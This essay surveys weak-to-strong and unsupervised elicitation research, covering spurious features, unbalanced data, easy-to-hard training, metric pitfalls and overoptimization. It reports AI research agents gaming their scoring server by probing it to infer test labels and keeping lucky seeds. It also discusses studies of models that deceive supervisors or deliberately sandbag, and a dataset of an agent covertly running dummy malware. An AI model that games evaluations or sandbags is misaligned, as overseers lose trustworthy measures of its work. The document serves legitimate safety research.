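Suppose a developer wants a model to check software for malicious code. Nearly all the code will be harmless. Some of it will be hard to classify even for someone who understands it fully, and a useful verdict may need more than a yes or no. The model may also respond more strongly to something other than whether the code is harmful, such as a comment claiming that a senior engineer has approved it. The usual test tasks avoid these difficulties because they have two equally common answers, every question has a correct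 answer, and no other feature of the text affects the model more strongly than the truth does.

### Taking the conveniences away

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the two possible answers but built datasets that lack each of the other conveniences. They used these to test two kinds of method for getting correct answers out of a model when people can't label the task. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. Easy-to-hard methods use correct labels from an easier task to try to get the model to do well on the hard one too.

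The researchers took school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K, each with one right and one wrong solution, and asked which was right. They then added a prominent but irrelevant feature. In one version, this was a sentence reporting a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In others, they added punctuation marks to one solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense. They also used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, and news-site comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both.

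For unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. In some, GPT-4o mini had honestly worked on a task. In others, it had pretended to do so while downloading and running dummy malware. Harmless sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data. They also varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics data from none to all.

To cover questions without an answer, one experiment mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims scores in between.

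All the methods used Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, its 70-billion-parameter version or both, depending on the test. Some methods prompted the model and compared the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. One of these repeatedly used the model's own earlier answers as examples in the prompt. Other methods trained linear probes on the model's activations. The best known, contrast-consistent search (CCS), creates two versions of every question, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores, since only one of them can be true. A similar method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the two versions differ most. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on correctly labelled statements that one number is larger than another.

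### What the methods found instead of the truth

Mentioning the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model, though they did not measure prominence separately.

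The result was starker for the political statements. When the prompt asked about political leaning, the answers matched the labels for political leaning best. When it asked about factual accuracy, the answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy for every method except those that combined many PCA probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from nearly every method matched the labels for toxicity about as closely as those for explicit content, or more closely.

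The results on unbalanced data were less uniform. CCS and PCA probes did at least as well as with balanced data when all the mathematics solutions in the training data were wrong, but much worse when all of them were right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both methods to fail in the all-wrong case. Both first subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions, which should also remove the information about truth if every one of those versions is false.

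The computer command task was scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random harmless sequence as safer than a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 99% or 100% harmless training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it never used the imbalanced data. With the smaller model, the probe reached only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

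These figures may even overstate how well the methods work. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have told some of them apart by which model wrote the commands.

To test whether methods recognise unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

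relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on political claims. Var is the variance, or spread, of the scores and μ is their average. If the averages are equal and the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, relative confidence is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. It is 0.5 if the method treats both kinds of claim alike. None of the methods that worked without correct labels for this data reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A developer would therefore have received good answers to the mathematics along with equally confident verdicts on matters of political opinion. (The measure also falls if a method simply scores the two kinds of text differently, and CCS did this.)

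Canavan and colleagues combined methods in the hope of doing better. One approach trained a probe on the CCS objective and the number comparisons together. Others combined 128 or 256 probes, either by majority vote or by giving more weight to the probes that did best on the number comparisons. Some of these combinations were more robust to irrelevant features, but none was reliable on all the tests.

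The methods failed despite some help that a real user would not have. A probe trained without labels can separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which. Canavan and colleagues therefore used correct labels to choose the direction with the better AUROC.

### Would a supervisor's labels prevent this?

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or finetuning, but they point out that weak-to-strong training losses that reward confidence resemble the unsupervised methods they tested. Whether the same problems arise depends on what the weak labels add.

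Labels can help a student ignore irrelevant features because they show which feature the supervisor wants. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the professor is right half the time, as if by coin flip. A student that follows the truth matches 70% of the labels, while one that follows the professor matches 50%. But if the supervisor trusts the professor on a random half of the questions and is right on 70% of the rest, following the professor matches 75% of the labels and following the truth matches only 60%. Labels protect the student only if the supervisor isn't misled by the same feature. The supervisors in Liu and colleagues' image experiments had this weakness because they identified animals partly by their background, and people who defer to experts may have it too.

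Unbalanced data more directly threatens the confidence loss, which sets its threshold so that half of each batch counts as positive. In a batch of 32 scripts with only one malicious script, the loss would treat 16 as malicious, including at least 15 harmless ones. If the supervisor gave one of those harmless scripts a 2% chance of being malicious, the training target for the largest students would be 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 1, or about 76%.

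Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions when the answers aren't balanced. This is better, but the estimate can still be far off when one answer is rare. If only 1% of scripts were malicious, a supervisor that catches 90% of malicious scripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 5.85% of all scripts, nearly six times the true proportion, and the threshold would be set to match.

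The confidence loss would probably also do badly on questions without an answer, because it makes the student more confident whether or not an answer exists. Plain finetuning doesn't do this, so a supervisor who expressed uncertainty in the labels could pass some of that uncertainty on to the student.

### Learning from the easy cases

People supervising a very capable model will probably judge its simpler work correctly and the rest unreliably. One response is to train the student model only on the labels they are sure of. Nearly all of these labels are correct, but they cover only part of the task, so the student has to generalize to cases nobody could label reliably. Burns and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their 2023 study. Hase and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* and Sun and colleagues' *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* both studied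 it in 2024.

Chess suits this experiment because every Lichess puzzle has a difficulty rating, based on how often people of different strengths solve it. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on the correct solutions to easy puzzles only, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1300. They then tested the models on puzzles of every difficulty and, separately, on hard ones rated 2000 or more.

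On the whole test set, the finetuned models did better than the same models without finetuning. They often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the ratings of those they had trained on. On the hard puzzles, however, they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

The two example puzzles that Burns and colleagues print suggest a possible reason. In the easy one, rated 695, the queen takes a rook with check, while in the hard one, rated 2253, she moves quietly to an empty square. A model trained on thousands of easy puzzles may learn to prefer forcing moves, which often fail in hard positions. The ratings are also a flawed measure of difficulty for models. They reflect people's success on the whole sequence of moves, while the model only had to find the first, and a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

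A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that training on easy cases had worked. In the target case, the developer could not check the hard cases separately because nobody could grade the answers.

The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each question by the size of the smallest model that reliably answered it. They then trained models on a fixed number of correctly labeled questions, varying the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions, so easy examples were worse training data. Still, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

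GPT-4 also judged which of two questions was easier, as a rough substitute for human opinion. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions by this measure did very well on harder ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for small models. If the ratings were noisy, some hard questions ended up in the "easy" training data, and the test was less demanding than it looked.

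### Nine agents and one score

By 2026, AI agents could search for better training methods much faster than people, which made the choice of test tasks more important. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents only one number to improve, the performance gap recovered (PGR), and the agents raised it from 0.23 to 0.97. They worked on chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, and their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

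Each agent started from a different broad suggestion, and they all shared their code and findings. They had no correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server and receive a PGR as often as they liked. One method that reached 0.93 used the CCS probe that Canavan and colleagues found unreliable on untidy data. It compared the probe's answers with the supervisor's labels and trained mostly on examples where the two agreed. This kind of method suits chat preferences because swapping the two responses gives a perfectly balanced dataset, which can't be done in a search for malicious code.

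Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, adjusting their settings but not their design. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method that scored highest on chat preferences reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double the best result by people. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's own answers before training, which were much poorer for code.

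Part of the code test consisted of programming problems harder than any in the training data, so the added difficulty probably also affected the results. The mathematics test included problems from the AIME, a demanding American competition, so a high score on that test is encouraging.

### Shortcuts to a high PGR

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and choose that answer. For code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and used the fact that some models were right more often than others. They also ran the programs to test whether the code worked.

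Some agents exploited the scoring. For each of the five test questions they were least sure about, they changed the answer, resubmitted their predictions, and inferred the correct label from whether PGR went up or down. Others trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model.

Anthropic disqualified entries when it detected such tricks. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts in advance, such as by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, but they had not predicted the ones the agents found. Testing on different questions of the same kind didn't expose these shortcuts, because the patterns in the mathematics and code data also held in the separate test sets. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for the whole search.

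Even among honest entries, the best result is partly luck when agents can score thousands of variations on one test. Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The 0.97 is therefore likely to be somewhat too high. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence, because the agents designed those methods for chat preferences and could not have built them around shortcuts in the mathematics and code data.

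### A trial on a production model

In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system and data, the method's half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, not 0.97.

The method treats each weak label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and prefers response A. If the strong model initially gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined probability is

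(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the result is 0.7, which is just the supervisor's own reliability. The method then has nothing to correct the label with.

Wen and colleagues think this is what happened. When they asked the base version of Sonnet 4 to choose between two responses, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this was because they had asked for one-letter answers, which gave the model no chance to reason first.

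Some evidence supports this. The method that failed on code also depended on the student's untrained answers, and it failed where those were poor. In the 2025 study where models labelled their own training data, labels from the same base model produced an assistant about as good as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. So the model probably contains useful preferences that a better procedure could elicit.

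But the trial changed both the models and the data at once, and Wen and colleagues report no ceiling for it, so there may have been little room for improvement. The agents may also have fitted their methods too closely to the small models and public datasets. Running the method on Sonnet 4 with the public data, and on the small models with the production data, would show which change mattered. Letting the model reason before it chooses would test their explanation directly.

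By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those methods reduced faults such as flattery and deception on benchmarks and did not involve weak supervisors.

### The same models on different data

High scores can fail to carry over even when only the data changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, with one pair of Llama models and one pair of Qwen models. The datasets differ in their prompts, their response style, and who or what labelled them.

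Plainly finetuned students scored on average only 1 point below models trained on correct labels when tested on the dataset the students had trained on. On the other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below models trained on correct labels for those datasets. Performance gap recovered (PGR), measured in the usual way, would not have shown the larger gap.

Most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels. Models trained on correct labels from one dataset also did worse on the others, by an average of 5.2 points, so weak supervision added only about 1.2 points. Le and colleagues reduced that to 0.2 with a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of the original model. The remaining 5.2 points would be a problem even for a developer with perfect labels, if the labeled questions were of a different kind from those the model would face.

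### When the gap is one question wide

One of the Qwen students in this study achieved a PGR of 15.4, or 1,537.5%. It had trained with the confidence loss on preferences for safer responses. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling 88.05%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The test had 1,222 questions, each worth about 0.08 points. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was therefore one question, while retraining the same model with a different random seed typically changed its score by about half a point. If the ceiling had been a tenth of a point lower, PGR would have been −61.5. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor, scoring 63.19% against the supervisor's 63.58%.

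If the gap is g points and chance raises the student's score by e points, PGR rises by e / g. The table shows how one point gained by chance changes the PGR of a student that actually recovers half of the gap.

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | True PGR | PGR with one lucky point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 | 2.5 |

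A sampling error of more than a point is ordinary. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. With 500 questions, each answer counts for 0.2 points. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that such variation could matter when the gap is small. For one pair of models, it found a gap of 8.2 points on 500 mathematics problems and 10.8 points on a much larger set.

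PGR is unusable when the supervisor scores above the ceiling, because the denominator is then negative and a student that improves on its supervisor gets a negative PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves it blank for two of the four tasks on which Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B.

Researchers can limit the problem by choosing models that are far apart in performance, as Wen and colleagues did, or by reporting the median over many tasks, as Burns and colleagues did. An average is riskier because one task with a tiny gap can outweigh all the others. The simplest safeguard is to publish the three scores behind each PGR, so readers can see whether the gap is ten points or one question.

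### What untidy tasks put in doubt

Estimates of how much of the performance gap a method recovers carry over least well to harder tasks. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap on the task they had optimised for and 47% on code, and another of their methods produced no improvement distinguishable from noise on a production model. A single performance gap recovered (PGR) score from a balanced dataset is a poor guide to how much the method would recover on rare, ambiguous or much harder cases.

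The ranking of methods may also change on harder tasks. A method that relies on the student model's own predictions can do very well where those predictions are good, but worse than plain finetuning where they are poor. The confidence loss came out ahead on question sets with balanced answers, but there is a specific reason to expect it to have problems when one answer is rare.

The finding that students can outperform their supervisors holds up better. When Le and colleagues tested plainly finetuned students on a new dataset, the students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 cases, tied in one and trailed by 0.04 points in the other, though some of the gains were within the noise. However, three of the six Qwen students did worse than their supervisors even on the dataset they had trained on.

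Plain finetuning seems insufficient on both tidy and untidy tasks, and the more elaborate methods have not yet been shown to be enough on untidy ones. The failures in Canavan and colleagues' tests are visible only because correct labels were available. Without such labels, a developer who asked a model which statements were true and received a list sorted by political leaning would have no score that revealed the mistake.

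## What do the experiments assume about the future model itself?

Researchers can make the test questions harder or less tidy, but the student is still one of today's models. Burns and colleagues' plan for aligning the first AI able to automate alignment research depends on four assumptions about that AI: it has no goals of its own, the concepts they elicit from it survive optimisation, it is only moderately more capable than its supervisors, and concepts such as honesty come naturally to it. They don't claim that these assumptions hold by default, and they want researchers to test each one or prepare for its failure.

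### A student with nothing to gain

Burns and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be highly intelligent but lack long-term goals, and so have no reason to mislead the people training it. Developers would elicit what this passive model knows and use that knowledge to build an aligned model, which might then pursue goals.

As far as anyone can tell, the student models in these experiments were passive, in that they didn't give wrong answers to serve a purpose of their own. When such a student gives a wrong answer, it either lacks the knowledge to answer correctly or has learned the supervisor's mistake in training. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen if a wrong answer did serve a student's own purpose.

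This assumption hardly affects the finding that students can outperform their supervisors. If a future model answered ten out of 10,000 questions wrong on purpose, its accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, and its PGR could still be close to 1. But if those ten questions were about whether a program is safe to run, the training method was not good enough. The assumption therefore matters most when judging whether a training method is sufficient. It also matters more for methods such as the confidence loss, which treat a student's disagreement with its supervisor as a sign that the student is right.

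In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), weak models taught stronger ones to judge which responses were harmless, while further training gave some of these students a conflicting objective, such as helpfulness. The students with conflicting objectives got some questions wrong that the others got right. Many were questions that the strong model could answer confidently after training on correct labels, but that its supervisor could not. The share of such questions grew as the gap in ability between the two models widened.

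Yang and colleagues call this deception, but a student without any intentions might behave the same way. Weak labels probably constrain a student less where the supervisor is unsure, so a competing objective would change its answers there first. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity in students trained without a conflict. They also point out that the share of these errors grew faster than the share of questions only the strong model could answer. That rules out one innocent explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of weaker constraints where the supervisor is unsure.

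Whatever their cause, errors are hardest for the supervisor to notice when they are concentrated where she knows least. But the experimenters introduced the conflict themselves, so the study can't show whether a pretrained model would have one.

A related study, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, reports that when researchers had trained a model to underperform deliberately, weaker supervisors could train this behaviour away, as long as the model could not tell training from later use. The Decoder article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* cautions that instilled behaviour may be more superficial than behaviour a model develops by itself, and notes that the tasks were short.

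The assumption of a passive student may also fit base models better than whatever replaces them. If future models get their most advanced abilities from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for achieving results, they may no longer be as passive as the students in these experiments by the time they have those abilities.

### Training against an elicited reward

Burns and colleagues did not optimise an assistant against their reward models. Their plan assumes either that developers will need only a little of this optimisation or that they can make the elicited concept robust enough to withstand a lot of it. In the most cautious case, people would just ask the model questions and read its answers.

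An accurate reward model can fail under optimisation because its rare errors stop being rare. Suppose it scores 999 responses in 1,000 sensibly but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the highest score of all. On ordinary test responses it looks nearly perfect. Now another model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that a worthless response wins is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

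which is about 1.6% for 16 responses and 63% for 1,000. Reinforcement learning goes further, since it makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well before. The worthless response could become its usual output.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how Gao and colleagues studied overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised other models against these. According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. The larger model supplied the labels here, whereas the weaker model supplies them in weak-to-strong training, so the point at which the true reward began to fall may not carry over.

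The same thing can happen with human judges. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people rated a model's answers higher after 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, but much lower after 158. The learned reward rose throughout, and a supervisor who could not judge the answers would have seen only that rise. The study's own method kept improving both the ratings and the reward, so the decline is avoidable in at least some cases. In a separate test, adding errors to 15% of the reward model's training labels made every method do worse.

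No study seems to have trained a strong reward model on a weaker model's labels and then optimised another model against it at length. Wen and colleagues came close in 2025, when they trained a chat assistant for 250,000 episodes against a reward model built on a base model's own labels. The assistant matched its human-supervised counterpart on average and learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. The faster learning could mean the reward was clearer or merely easier to satisfy. The finished assistants were graded by another reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, which would have missed any flaw it shared with the reward used in training.

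In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) could score results against known answers. They trained a reward model to check the steps of solutions to easy competition mathematics problems, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In some runs, that model was also trained on hard problems, with feedback only from the reward model. They compared two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

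| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| DPO on easy problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on easy and hard problems | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| PPO on easy and hard problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The improvement was almost entirely on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which amounts to three more problems solved, since these percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems. With DPO, practising on hard problems lowered accuracy on hard problems below its starting level. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems with known answers, which may have hidden some of the decline that longer training would cause.

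They suspect over-optimisation in another of their results. When they used the reward model to choose among many solutions, taking the highest-scoring one worked less well than a vote weighted by each solution's score. One badly overrated solution can win if only the top score counts, but in a weighted vote it usually needs others that reach the same answer.

The labels in that study were reliable, whereas *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) examines weaker supervision. A 410-million-parameter model provided useful rewards for training a model nearly 17 times its size. But standard methods such as DPO made a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model steadily worse when they trained it on weaker preference data.

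The weak-to-strong method with the highest PGR for reward modelling might not produce the best assistant. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that 70-billion-parameter reward models were best at picking a good answer out of 16, while a 13-billion-parameter one trained on a larger mixture of data did best on a standard benchmark. Neither improvement translated easily into a better assistant.

Optimisation also produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and a student's advantage over its supervisor may not last on those responses. Le and colleagues used a penalty for drifting away from the original model, yet one of their Qwen students, which beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the dataset it had trained on, trailed it by 2.61 points on another.

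### A gap of ten thousand times

The plan requires the first models that can automate alignment research to be only moderately superhuman. As an example, Burns and colleagues suggest a gap of at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a model trained with 100 times the computing power and algorithms 100 times as efficient would be four orders of magnitude ahead.

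The models tested spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute, so a gap of four is well within the measured range. But the supervisor in the target case is a person, and nobody knows where to place a person on that scale. A person might match a small model on one task and a very large one on another. The future student would also be beyond the largest model tested, even if the gap were the same size.

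PGR rose with student size on language tasks, fell in chess and stayed low in reward modelling. To extrapolate from one of these trends, a developer would have to know which of these tasks the new task resembles. Burns and colleagues list reliable extrapolation over many orders of magnitude as an open question.

Even a rising PGR can hide a growing problem. The student's remaining shortfall is

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling score − weak score)

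If PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 20 points to 40, the student recovers a larger share of the gap but falls 16 points short of the ceiling instead of 10. If Yang and colleagues' trend holds more widely, more of the remaining errors could also be ones the supervisor can't detect.

The ranking of methods may also change with model size. The confidence loss went from slightly harmful to very helpful as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed when their AI agents searched for methods on small models. They think these approaches might work on more capable models, and that methods that do well on small models might fail on large ones.

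Burns and colleagues also assume that somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough to help align far more capable ones. In their bootstrapping experiments, the intermediate models already existed. In the target case, developers would have to build each intermediate model, align it and put it to work before a much stronger one arrived. The experiments can't show whether developers will have time to do this, even if they show that smaller steps help.

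### Is honesty a natural concept?

The last assumption about the student is that the future model will have a concept such as honesty in a form that people can elicit, and that it will apply the concept to new cases as people would want if they understood everything the model understands.

The first claim has some support. Burns and colleagues cite John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. A model that predicts human writing has some use for a concept of truth, because what people write often depends on what is true.

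In Wen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model could reach such a concept from a bad start. When they made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on the test of common misconceptions fell only moderately, because the search corrected early mistakes. Models also learned much more from labels they chose themselves than from equally accurate labels with random errors, presumably because the chosen labels fitted their own understanding of the task. The larger Llama model came closer than the smaller one to the results of training on correct labels.

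*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to moral judgements. A reward model trained without human labels reached 71–75% accuracy, close to that of a model trained with them. But people had already made the judgements it was tested against and had written a great deal about similar ones.

The main argument against relying on naturalness is that several concepts natural to a model may fit the same labels. One of them is probably what people would believe, as the human simulator illustrates. Canavan and colleagues asked for factual accuracy and mostly got political leaning, which was evidently natural to the model too. By contrast, a preference for poems that mention the sun was clear to the people who invented it, but a model could not guess it. Wen and colleagues therefore still want people to check that a model interprets a principle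 as they intended.

How natural a concept appears also depends on the method used to find it. On the misconceptions test, CCS probes reached 63%, while Wen and colleagues' own method reached 90.9% in the same experiments. Someone who had tried only the probes might have concluded that the model had a poor grasp of truth.

Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes, whereas truthfulness depends on whether the report is true. Their experiments compare answers with correct labels, so they measure truthfulness rather than honesty. This scoring penalizes a student model for honestly reporting a mistaken belief and rewards it for giving the expected answer without believing it.

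The second claim is harder to test because it concerns cases that people can't judge. Researchers can hide the answers to difficult mathematics problems and see whether the concept of correctness a model learned on easy problems carries over to them. The results are useful evidence about mathematics, where a fixed standard applies at every level, but weaker evidence about whether a model would apply "harmless" as we would want to a technology nobody has thought of.

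### How much can one experiment leave out?

Burns and colleagues could reply that no single experiment needs to include all of this, because their plan doesn't rely on weak-to-strong training alone. Developers would also examine the trained model with interpretability tools and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave).

This is a good reply when the missing difficulty is separate from the question under study. Researchers can use a passive student to learn how random and systematic errors affect training, and that knowledge will be useful however quickly AI improves. A method that fails even with a passive student and no optimisation is also unlikely to work under harder conditions.

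The reply is much weaker when the difficulties interact. One experiment might show that a student trained on weak labels recovers most of the performance gap, and another that a reward model trained on reliable labels withstands reinforcement learning. Together they would not show that a reward model trained on weak labels withstands it, because optimisation may favour the very outputs that the reward model overrates due to errors in those labels. Researchers could test this directly on Sun and colleagues' mathematics problems by training the reward model on a small model's labels instead of correct ones, optimising against it for much longer than would normally be sensible, and using the known answers to see when accuracy starts to fall.
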